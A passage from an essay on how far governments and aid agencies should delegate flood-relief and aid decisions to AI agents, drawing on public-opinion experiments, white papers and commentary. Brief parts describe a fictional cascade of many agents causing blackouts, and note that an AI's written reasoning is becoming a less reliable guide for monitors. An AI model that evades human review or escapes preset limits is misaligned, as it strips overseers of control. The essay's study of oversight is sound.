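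Even with immunity, the agency can make a binding promise to itself and its partners. The plan it agrees with the government before the flood season could let an independent reviewer order a payment to any settlement the agent missed, with a deadline of a few days and money already set aside.

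## What makes the public accept or reject a machine's decision

An independent reviewer could get money to a village that an AI agent missed, but the villagers might still object to an AI agent deciding who gets help. Even people in the town that the agent put first might object.

### Trust, legitimacy and trustworthiness

People can trust a system to do its job well without regarding it as legitimate, which means believing that it has the right to decide. A resident might expect the flood agent to find the endangered districts faster than any official and still think that only an elected council may choose between the town and the poorest households.

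A system is trustworthy if it does what it is supposed to do, whatever people believe about it. *Fiduciary Responsibility* (Harper and Weber, 2023) describes a definition under which trust is warranted when a person has reason to anticipate correctly what an AI's decisions will do. If an agent has paid a town on time in three floods, residents there have some reason to trust it with their own payments, but they have learned nothing about how it treats a village missing from its map.

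Most people cannot inspect an algorithm, so they judge the institution that runs it. Harper and Weber apply a sociological theory in which people are more likely to accept a risky technology if it is competent, brings a public benefit and comes from an institution that acts with integrity. The flood agency could therefore lose public acceptance by hiding a known fault in a map, however accurate its AI agent is overall.

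### More trust, less control

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) treats a government's use of AI as a principal-agent problem, like that of a manager who leaves a decision to a better-informed employee. The public is the ultimate principal, and delegation creates three tensions: whether people can understand how the system decides (assessability), whether the government could take the work back after its staff have left or lost their skills (dependency), and whether anyone can effectively challenge a decision (contestability). The researchers fear a "failure by success", in which early gains in speed encourage governments to use more AI until the public notices how much control it has lost.

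To test this, they showed 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of how a government handles tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some described human officials who were slow and sometimes made mistakes. Others described a fast, accurate AI system, and some of these included an extra paragraph about one of the three tensions.

The purely favourable description of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised people's sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. With any of the three added paragraphs, the sense of losing control rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below its level for human officials. About two thirds of these participants, or slightly more, wanted the state to use less AI. The results were similar for tax, welfare and bail, although a bail decision can put someone in jail.

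The added paragraphs probably exaggerate the effect of the tensions, because they described failures as well as risks. In the tax version of the dependency paragraph, the authority had made systematic errors and no longer had the expertise to find the cause, which would make anyone trust it less. The contestability paragraph put the blame on "an anonymous machine", and one question about control then used the similar phrase "anonymous forces". No description featured human officials whom nobody could understand or challenge, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop was due to AI. The favourable description provides better evidence, because people felt less in control even when they had read nothing negative.

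### The comparison people have in mind

Opinions about AI also depend on what people compare it with. In a preregistered experiment led by Florian Stoeckel, more than 11,000 people in eight European countries rated how likely they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring, both from AI and from human recruiters. Half rated AI first, which made them more worried about human recruiters, according to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*. People who rated the humans first were less worried about AI.

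Stoeckel's explanation is that each comparison draws attention to the weaknesses of human decision-makers. Anchoring could produce the same pattern. If people think AI is the greater risk and their second answer stays close to their first, rating AI first would raise the rating for humans, and rating humans first would lower the rating for AI. The university doesn't report how large the shifts were, and people's worries about their own job applications may not carry over to a decision about districts.

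Whatever the cause, the order of two questions changed people's opinions of AI, even though no AI system had changed. In the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, Stoeckel warns that advocates could win acceptance by dwelling on human bias instead of demonstrating that a particular system is fair. For example, the flood agency could publicise its staff's past mistakes, and trust in the agent might rise even if it kept using the same old map.

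### How much a human or an appeal is worth

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, measured how much different safeguards matter to the people a system judges. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between two hiring systems, and randomly varied six features of the systems.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it (percentage points) |
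|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from the AI, instead of the AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human decides among applicants who passed the AI's screening, instead of the AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human will look again at a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
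| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Job seekers valued a human decision about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. They valued an appeal almost the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10 qualified applicants in 100 or 30, and Wang and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than about 3 percentage points. An appeal should have been worth much more at the higher error rate if applicants wanted it only to correct mistakes. Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, but they acknowledge other explanations, such as applicants doubting that appeals work in a system that makes so many errors. The choices were hypothetical, and the appeals took no time or effort.

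The two forms of human involvement protect people very differently, because when the AI screens first, the human never sees the applicants the AI rejected. Yet job seekers preferred the other arrangement by only 3 points, and this preference did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common. Residents might likewise find the flood director's signature almost as reassuring as a full review, even if the agent had already dropped their district.

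*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) comes closer to a policy-level decision. In this study, 1,205 people each judged one of two ways of choosing sites for wind turbines in Germany. Either a citizens' council proposed the sites, or an AI system did, using data that included local acceptance of turbines. A regional authority made the final decision in both cases.

The study separates three kinds of legitimacy. People rated the citizens' council 0.23 points higher than the AI arrangement on a five-point scale for input legitimacy (citizens' influence on the decision). Ratings didn't differ significantly for throughput legitimacy (a fair and appropriate procedure), where a gap of more than about 0.1 points is unlikely, or for output legitimacy (expected results and satisfaction with the decision). Because the council itself gave citizens a visible role, the experiment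 can't isolate the effect of AI, and Lünich and colleagues think the gap might be smaller if AI were compared with ordinary planning by officials. They also told some participants that energy had become a weapon in an economic conflict. This didn't make the AI arrangement more acceptable, so an agency shouldn't assume that an emergency will make people accept one.

These results seem to show less opposition than general surveys, in which only about 15% of Germans favour using AI in political decisions. People may worry less about a concrete proposal with a human in charge than about the idea of AI in politics. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an earlier German experiment in which people consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate but were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers.

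There is less evidence on how the stakes of a decision affect acceptance. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026), 43 people renewed an identity card and applied for social housing at a kiosk, with different divisions of work between AI and humans. The ratings showed no significant effects, but each arrangement had only about 14 participants, too few to detect anything but large differences between them. In interviews, participants wanted to explain their circumstances before the decision and to have human oversight that was more than symbolic.

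### People who depend on the decision

Most people who answer surveys about welfare don't receive it. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) compared claimants with other people in three studies with 3,249 participants in the US and UK (*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*). In the first two studies, participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more claims.

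On average, respondents accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections in the US, and 5 points more in the UK, in exchange for a decision one week sooner. Claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by almost 6 points out of 100 in both countries. About a fifth of the US sample were claimants, so their answers lowered the overall average by about 1.2 points, and an agency that looked only at that average would barely notice their objections.

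Asking other people to speak for claimants doesn't solve this. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, even though the UK study paid them for accurate guesses. In the third study, claimants, who are the ones waiting for the money, gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

The offer of an appeal had no significant effect on British participants, even though they believed it was real. This seems to conflict with the job seekers' answers, but job seekers were comparing two AI systems, and an appeal made one of them better. The British participants were choosing between AI and a public servant, and an appeal may do little for someone who doesn't want AI to make the decision. It may also come too late for a person who needs the money for food. *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong,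 Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024), an earlier version of the work, dates the first two surveys to 2022. Opinions may have changed since ChatGPT made AI familiar.

Evidence from people who receive aid in poorer countries is much weaker. The Star's *In Middle East, poor miss out as 'faulty' algorithms target aid* (2023) describes Asma Ibrahim, an unemployed mother of five in northern Lebanon, where a formula funded by the World Bank ranks applicants for a benefit. She was refused, and rang a hotline twice a week without learning why. Some of her neighbours received the money, and she blamed corruption. One interview can't show how common this reaction is, but even an accurate formula could hardly have reassured her when nobody explained the result.

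People may also avoid an aid agency. The Red Cross and Red Crescent consulted more than 16,000 migrants in 15 countries in 2022. According to the Migration Policy Institute, an American research organisation, the results suggest that fear of detention and deportation may stop many from seeking help. The research wasn't about AI, but an agent that combines records from several government databases could give these migrants another reason to stay away. A survey of registered recipients would miss them.

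### Accepting the money, rejecting the process

The process matters beyond solving a household's problem this season because it determines who will have power over the next decision. The town's residents can welcome their money and still worry that nobody could explain or stop the agent if it put them last next year. The British experiment that described AI favourably found a similar combination, with trust in government and the sense of lost control rising together.

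People can also choose a process and then dislike what comes out of it. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, let participants in an online experiment choose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute money between players. Most chose the algorithm, but people were happier with decisions made by humans, according to Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*

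Using a service is therefore weak evidence of accepting it. The American job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. Flood victims have even less choice, so if most of them took the payments, the agency would learn very little about whether they accept the AI agent.

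People are less likely to accept a decision that goes against them. When they still accept it as fair, political scientists call this "losers' consent". Wang and colleagues cite older psychological research, which found that a fair procedure matters most to people with bad outcomes, and that having a say makes a decision seem fairer even when people are heard too late to change it.

Besides making decisions, AI can help people understand each other's views. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and a display shows those experiences next to predicted support for the policy. In an experiment with 181 people, using the display increased perceived legitimacy and trust, even though every participant saw decisions that went against their own preferences. The flood agency could use a similar system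 to let the rural district hear why the town came first, and let the town hear how waiting would harm the rural district. But a display that makes a bad decision easier to accept could also help an agency avoid correcting it.

### What this means for officials who fear blame

Some officials may want to delegate a decision so that the machine takes the blame. This might protect them after a single mistake, such as a bad payment, but leave the public unwilling to accept the agent's next proposal. Lünich and colleagues cite research by Waldman and Martin in which human mistakes damaged perceived legitimacy more than algorithmic ones did. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make an error.

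People may lose trust in the government even if they still trust the official. In the British welfare study, the AI programs that people liked least were also the ones they said would most reduce their trust in the government (a correlation of 0.77 for claimants and 0.84 for others). The same people answered both questions one after the other, which may have strengthened the correlation.

A signature offers little protection if people discover that it is a formality. Wuttke and colleagues' paragraph on contestability in tax described an official who had to sign every assessment but adopted most of them without review. People who read it felt almost as little control as those who read that nobody could understand the system or do without it. A director who worries about blame would be safer announcing the order of priorities before the flood, defending it publicly and showing which districts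 the agent left out. The director would then face criticism sooner, while residents can still change the plan.

### Public opinion and consent

One could object that the public is a poor guide to what a government should delegate. People's answers shift with the order of the questions, and they often know little about the subject. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) notes that people often disagree and hesitate when deciding who should receive a kidney, even in controlled experiments. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) describes an algorithm that uses survey participants' preferences to match patients with donors. The paper recommends research on letting experts correct the results, because even a representative sample of the public would lack knowledge about transplants.

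This is a good reason not to use a survey to decide which flood model is accurate, but a weaker reason to exclude the public from choosing between the town and the poorest households, since expertise can't settle that choice. If people's answers are unstable, an agency can give them information and time to discuss it, as a citizens' council does.

Consent also matters apart from the quality of the decision, because people who must live with a far-reaching decision have a claim to a say in who makes it, even if an agent would have reached the same result. Defenders of expert judgement can reply that if residents reject an agent that would have saved more lives, some people will die who needn't have, and they may not be the ones who rejected it.

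People who answer a survey favourably haven't agreed to anything, so their answers don't amount to consent. A vote by an elected council comes closer, but the town's majority could approve an agent whose errors fall mainly on the rural district. The town's consent can't make up for that, so the agency would need to ask the rural residents separately. It would also need to ask before the flood season, because a family that has run out of food is in no position to refuse $100.

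## The main views on how far to delegate

People who agree that families in no position to refuse $100 also need it quickly still disagree about how much of the decision an agent should take over. Most of them hold one of four views. The first is that the flood agency's agent should choose the districts and pay out the $2 million itself. The second is that the agent should rank the districts and the director should decide. The third is that a council should set the order of priorities and a spending cap before the season, and the agent should make payments within those limits. The fourth is that officials should rank the districts themselves and use the agent only to arrange the transfers.

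### Delegating widely

In *The Agentic State*, a white paper from a government technology centre in Berlin, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for letting agents decide. Lead author Luukas Ilves is Estonia's former chief information officer. They argue that governments built their organisations for stable times, so these organisations cannot cope when one shock sets off another. Emergency services have separate chains of command, share little live data and wait for a person at every step. Ilves and colleagues want agents to take the first steps in a crisis before officials can react, for example by raising alert levels, sending out repair teams and answering requests for help. Officials would supervise the agents without approving each action.

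Their other main argument is that agents could be fairer than officials, who can take bribes, favour people they know or treat similar cases differently. An agent could apply the same rules to everyone, and a full log of its decisions would leave less room for abuse. Ilves and colleagues ask whether the right to a human decision should be absolute, or whether people who insist on one should accept a longer wait or a charge.

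The UAE government gives similar reasons for its own plan, which it expects to lower costs, raise productivity and speed up services, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Supporters also think waiting is risky. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*, a summary of the white paper's October 2025 edition, private companies will fill the gaps in public services if governments hesitate, and governments will end up with systems that others designed for commercial purposes.

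Applying a rule consistently helps only if the rule is sound, as Robodebt showed. Ilves and colleagues suggest, as one goal, that agents settle routine benefit claims with more than 97% accuracy. An office with a million claims could meet that goal and still get almost 30,000 wrong. Whether this would be an improvement depends on how many its staff get wrong now.

Critics also worry about many agents acting at once. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), a column that calls the white paper highly speculative, describes a fictional internet fault in 2028. The fault is minor, but it spreads through the agents of cloud companies, power utilities and investors. Each agent does what its owner wanted, but together they cause blackouts and a market crash. Something similar could plausibly happen on a smaller scale in relief work. If five aid agencies'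 agents read the same forecast and each orders tents from the nearest warehouse, they could empty it and leave nothing for the next basin, a problem that testing one agent at a time wouldn't reveal.

Ilves and colleagues accept that uncoordinated agents could work against each other. They call for shared protocols, a responsible person or institution for every agent, and a way for people to override high-risk decisions as they happen. These proposals are reasonable, but most have not been put into practice. Their white paper largely excludes AI safety, ethics and regulation, and they concede that even the most digitally advanced administrations were only beginning to experiment.

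### Letting agents inform while officials decide

Most aid agencies want AI to help their staff decide. UNHCR (2025) plans to use AI to "inform" humanitarian policy, decisions and emergency response. It quotes Etyemezian, who speaks for the agency on innovation, as saying that decisions that affect people's lives "must remain in human hands".

The best argument for this view comes from Annan (2026), an AI enthusiast who leads research at the International Rescue Committee (IRC). In *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, Annan notes that aid has shrunk by 25% since 2024 while clinics and schools close, and considers it a moral duty to find out whether AI can help. But people in a crisis have the least power to refuse a technology or contest its errors, so Annan thinks it should never be tested on them.

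The IRC tested an AI assistant for its information service in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya for six months before using it with clients. Moderators and protection officers scored its answers for safety, attention to the client's needs and sensitivity to trauma. The share that passed rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. Because almost one answer in four still failed, the IRC had a person check every response and did not use the model for the most sensitive questions. That way it could keep much of the gain in speed without letting the assistant answer alone. The checks still have to be thorough, because a moderator who caught four in five of the failures would let through about five bad answers in every hundred the assistant wrote.

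This view is hard to apply to tools that influence a decision without making it. Undark (2026) reports that the UK Home Office saved time with AI tools that summarise asylum interviews and find policy information, but that some summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. The larger concern is that such tools can affect which cases officials treat as urgent, even though an official decides every case. The World Food Programme faces a similar risk when it uses satellite and drone images to find stranded people. Its chief data officer told Mukherjee that the agency can now send teams exactly where they are needed. But if the analysis misses a place, the agency may send no team there, even though no official decided to leave it out.

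Annan would probably reply that AI can also help officials find people they would otherwise have missed. The IRC plans to use satellite images to find children who never appeared in a census and then vaccinate them. It hopes to find 10 to 20% more children and cut the cost per child by 25%, although the pilots in Somalia had not begun when Annan wrote in October 2026. If the pilots succeed, choosing not to use the tool would also affect who gets help. But a moderator can often recognise a bad answer to a refugee's question, whereas a director can't tell from a ranking of districts which village is missing. The IRC's results therefore support human review of answers to refugees more than human review of district rankings.

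### Delegating under rules set beforehand

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that people who delegate to AI face the same two problems as legislatures that delegate to agencies that know more than they do. A parliament can't set the safe level of every chemical, so it creates an agency to do it and lets courts check the work. But the agency may know far more than the judges, and it may drift from its purpose or serve the industry it regulates. Caputo draws several conditions for delegating to AI from American administrative law.

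| Condition | In US administrative law | What it could mean for the flood agent |
|---|---|---|
| A limited purpose | Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow | Help the poorest households at risk first, and spend no more than 2 million dollars |
| Reserved matters | Congress must be extremely explicit when it hands over questions of major importance | The agent can't change the order of priorities |
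| Reasons and procedure | Courts check that an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons | The agent lists every forecast and map it found and gives its reason for each choice |
| Public participation | Agencies announce proposed rules and consider comments | Districts comment on the priorities before the season, and the agency has to answer |

The third condition is especially important because a judge who can't tell whether a chemical limit is right can still find out whether the agency ignored a study. Caputo would also keep people involved at particular points. In one example, an AI company lets an AI system decide where to send its red teams, the testers who try to make its products misbehave. The system has to explain its choices, and a person has to approve any huge shift in resources. The flood agency could similarly require the director's signature whenever the agent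 allocated more than a fifth of the money differently from last season.

Caputo writes about the governance of AI itself, such as deciding how dangerous a model must be before it needs a full evaluation, so applying the conditions to flood relief extends them beyond Caputo's subject. The closest example to relief is computing power, which some AI companies already ration with software that routes each user's request to a larger or smaller model. Caputo suggests that if access to computing power ever became essential, people might need procedural rights like those they have when an agency distributes essential benefits.

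*Delegation Without Living Governance* (Rohde, 2026) makes the most direct challenge. It argues that setting rules in advance and holding people to account afterwards worked for machines that replaced physical labour or sped up calculation, but fails once agents exercise judgement at machine speed. A court can take a year to review one regulation, while an agent distributing flood aid could pay 5,000 households overnight. An agent's stated reasons are also harder to test than an official's. Caputo hopes researchers will be able to learn more about why an AI system acted than courts can learn about why a human-run agency did, partly by monitoring the system's written reasoning, although that reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide.

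Supporters can reply that some limits work without anyone understanding the agent. Payment software can enforce a spending cap in a fraction of a second, and aid agencies already use flood triggers for which they settle the forecast, threshold and plan months ahead. This answers Rohde's point about speed, but only for limits that software can check. A rule such as "help the poorest first" still needs a definition of poverty, and an agent free to choose the dataset could change who counts as poor without breaking the rule.

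### Keeping some decisions for people

In an April 2026 commentary, Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh call the UAE's plan reckless. Ramos oversaw the drafting of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's minister for digital transformation. They argue that a caseworker's mistake harms one person, while an agent's can harm thousands before anyone notices. In their view, nobody can trace the cause by the time the harm appears, because each of the agent's steps builds on the one before. People then have to prove the system wrong, which is hardest for those with little time, money or legal help.

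Their main concern is accountability. They argue that a government owes people a duty of care based on human judgement, and that when it lets agents decide, nobody can clearly say who made a decision. They cite as evidence the Dutch benefits scandal, Robodebt and the cuts to home care in Arkansas and Idaho. In the Dutch case, they write, the state wrongly accused about 35,000 families and took more than 2,000 children into care.

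Kapila argues in a June 2026 essay in The National that choosing whom to help is a moral act that nobody can code into an algorithm. Everyone in aid agrees on saving lives, but they mean incompatible things by it. One agency might try to save as many people as possible, while another might start with those closest to death. An algorithm would favour whatever is easy to measure, and if it learned from past spending, it would also give low priority to the crises donors forgot. Kapila adds that a person who rations aid at least feels the weight of the choice, and that a tired and underfunded profession will be tempted to let a machine make the choice instead.

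Ramos and Stojmenova Duh would accept AI that augments human decisions, which is close to what the aid agencies want. But by Kapila's reasoning, a director who signs an agent's ranking hasn't made the moral choice, because the agent has already made it.

The difficulty is that people were responsible for the scandals, and human donors neglected the forgotten crises. Kapila concedes that aid workers already use severity scores and spreadsheets to ration help, and calls this a kind of AI run by hand.

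Kapila replies that AI would complete this dehumanisation by hiding the calculation. The essay contrasts two Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. When Razia was wrongly dropped from a food register, a chatbot passed her problem to a person who could decide, and she was back on the register within a day. Azmat, an elderly man who couldn't update his biometric record, lost his aid and could reach nobody. Their stories are a good argument for letting people reach a human after a mistake, but they don't show that a human must draw up the register, and a chatbot helped Razia get back on it.

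### An ideal official or an overstretched one

Supporters of the four views could agree on most of these facts and still disagree about what to compare an agent with. Ilves and colleagues have in mind an office with a backlog and outdated records, while Ramos and Stojmenova Duh have in mind an official who exercises judgement and can explain it. Such officials are scarce in humanitarian aid, where the UN now gives priority to 88 million of an estimated 500 million people in dire need, according to The National. More than four in five people in need are already left out without anyone looking carefully at each case.

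The comparison matters because delay does harm. Suppose a relief payment loses 10% of its value for each day of delay, and a wrong payment is worth nothing. An agent that pays at once and is right 90% of the time then does as well as an official who is right 94% of the time and takes about ten hours. If the official takes two days, the agent is clearly better. If wrong payments do harm as well as waste money, the official can take longer and still do as well as the agent.

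In practice, delays don't always do much harm. In the trial in Nepal and Bangladesh, getting cash a month or more earlier brought only modest and temporary gains, so a ten-hour delay may hardly matter for cash, though it would for rescue boats. Acting quickly also doesn't require an agent, since the UN released its hurricane money for Cuba within minutes under a preset rule. The need for speed is a reason to avoid slow approvals during a crisis, but it supports preset rules as much as wide delegation.

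Kapila also doubts that AI can make up for the funding shortage. Kapila estimates that about 40% of humanitarian work happens in offices and that AI makes some industries about 25% more efficient, so it could replace roughly a tenth of human effort (0.4 × 0.25). Official humanitarian aid fell by 36% in a year. Even if agencies spent all their money on staff, they could then do only about 71% of their former work (0.64 ÷ 0.9). The 25% figure may be too low for newer AI agents. If they could do all the office work, the reduced budget would cover slightly more work than before (0.64 ÷ 0.6), but agencies also have to buy food and medicine, which AI can't replace.

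The agency could test this comparison by including two groups of staff in its trial on past floods, one with the usual workload and deadlines and one with plenty of time. If the agent did no better than the busy staff, the case for wide delegation would lose its main support. If it did better than them even in poorly mapped districts, people who want officials to decide could no longer argue that human decisions protect the public from errors. They would have to argue on grounds of accountability, or show how the agency could pay for enough staff to match the group with plenty of time.

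### Whether limits hold once agents are in use

Three of the four views each depend on a limit. In one, the director must keep deciding; in another, the agent must stay within its rules; and in the third, officials must keep making the choices reserved for them. Rohde expects such limits to fail, while Caputo thinks institutions can maintain them.

Aid agencies have been slow to set rules for using AI. Three quarters of humanitarian workers use AI regularly in their jobs, but fewer than a quarter of organisations have a formal policy on it, according to the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *An introduction to human in the loop* (2026). The World Food Programme's AI strategy for 2025 to 2027 includes the UN rule against leaving life-and-death decisions to AI. In it, the agency acknowledges that it had not yet set up its framework for governing AI or the specialised teams for checking models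 and managing risks. At the time, it was already using an agentic system to forecast conflicts and economic shocks. The agency may have made progress on governance since then.

American administrative law gives some support to both sides, because the Supreme Court was able to correct the limit on agencies' discretion but took 40 years to do so. In 1984 the Court told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. It reversed itself in 2024, having decided that this gave agencies too much freedom and too little oversight.

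A limit can fail even if the agent never breaks it, because managers can raise it. Suppose the agency lets its agent pay up to 200,000 dollars per district without a signature. Managers might raise the limit to 500,000 dollars during a busy week and never lower it again. Auditors might then find no payment over the limit, even though some were above the original 200,000 dollars.

The useful evidence would therefore be a record, over several seasons and in several agencies, of who changed the limits and whether anyone outside the agency had a say. If managers kept loosening the limits under pressure, supporters of preset rules would have to put them where managers can't change them, such as in a law or a donor agreement. Aid agencies that promise human decisions would face the same problem if their directors had stopped changing anything. If the limits stayed in place through a few bad floods,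 Rohde's argument and the fear that a small delegation inevitably leads to a large one would both look much weaker.

### Whether a rule can settle a moral choice in advance

Kapila claims that nobody can code a moral choice, which seems to rule out preset rules altogether. But in the same essay, Kapila says that AI's benefits are strongest in anticipatory action, and praises the cash that households in Bangladesh received before a flood. People had agreed beforehand on the rules for who would be paid. The two positions are consistent if what matters is that people make the moral choice, even if they make it months early and software carries it out.

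It is unclear how well policymakers can foresee the cases their rules will cover. A council might decide to help the poorest households first in a flood, then learn that most of them live on high ground while slightly better-off families are about to lose their homes. Some members would want to keep the rule, arguing that changing it under pressure favours whoever complains loudest. Others would say they never meant it to cover such a case.

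To find out how often this happens, the agency could give council members and residents the facts of 100 cases after each flood and ask whom they would help first, before showing them what the rule had done. If they disagreed with the rule in only three cases, Kapila's objection would matter little in practice. If they disagreed in 30, it would matter what those cases had in common. If nearly all of them involved new settlements, for example, another clause could fix the problem. If the cases had nothing in common, a rule would be a poor substitute for judgement, and supporters of preset rules would have to leave such choices to people. The town and the rural district might also disagree with the rule in opposite directions, which would show that they had never agreed on the priorities.

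Better rules wouldn't answer Kapila's argument that someone ought to feel the weight of the choice. Part of that argument can be tested, because people who feel responsible may behave differently afterwards. In the donation experiments by Hüholt and Szech, participants who delegated the choice felt less responsible for it. Researchers could check whether directors who rank the districts themselves are more likely than those who delegate the ranking to visit the district that came last, or to find money for it later. If they are, an agency that delegates the ranking would need something to replace that sense of duty, such as compulsory visits. If they aren't, Kapila could still hold that a person should feel that weight, but the reason would have to be respect for the people left out.
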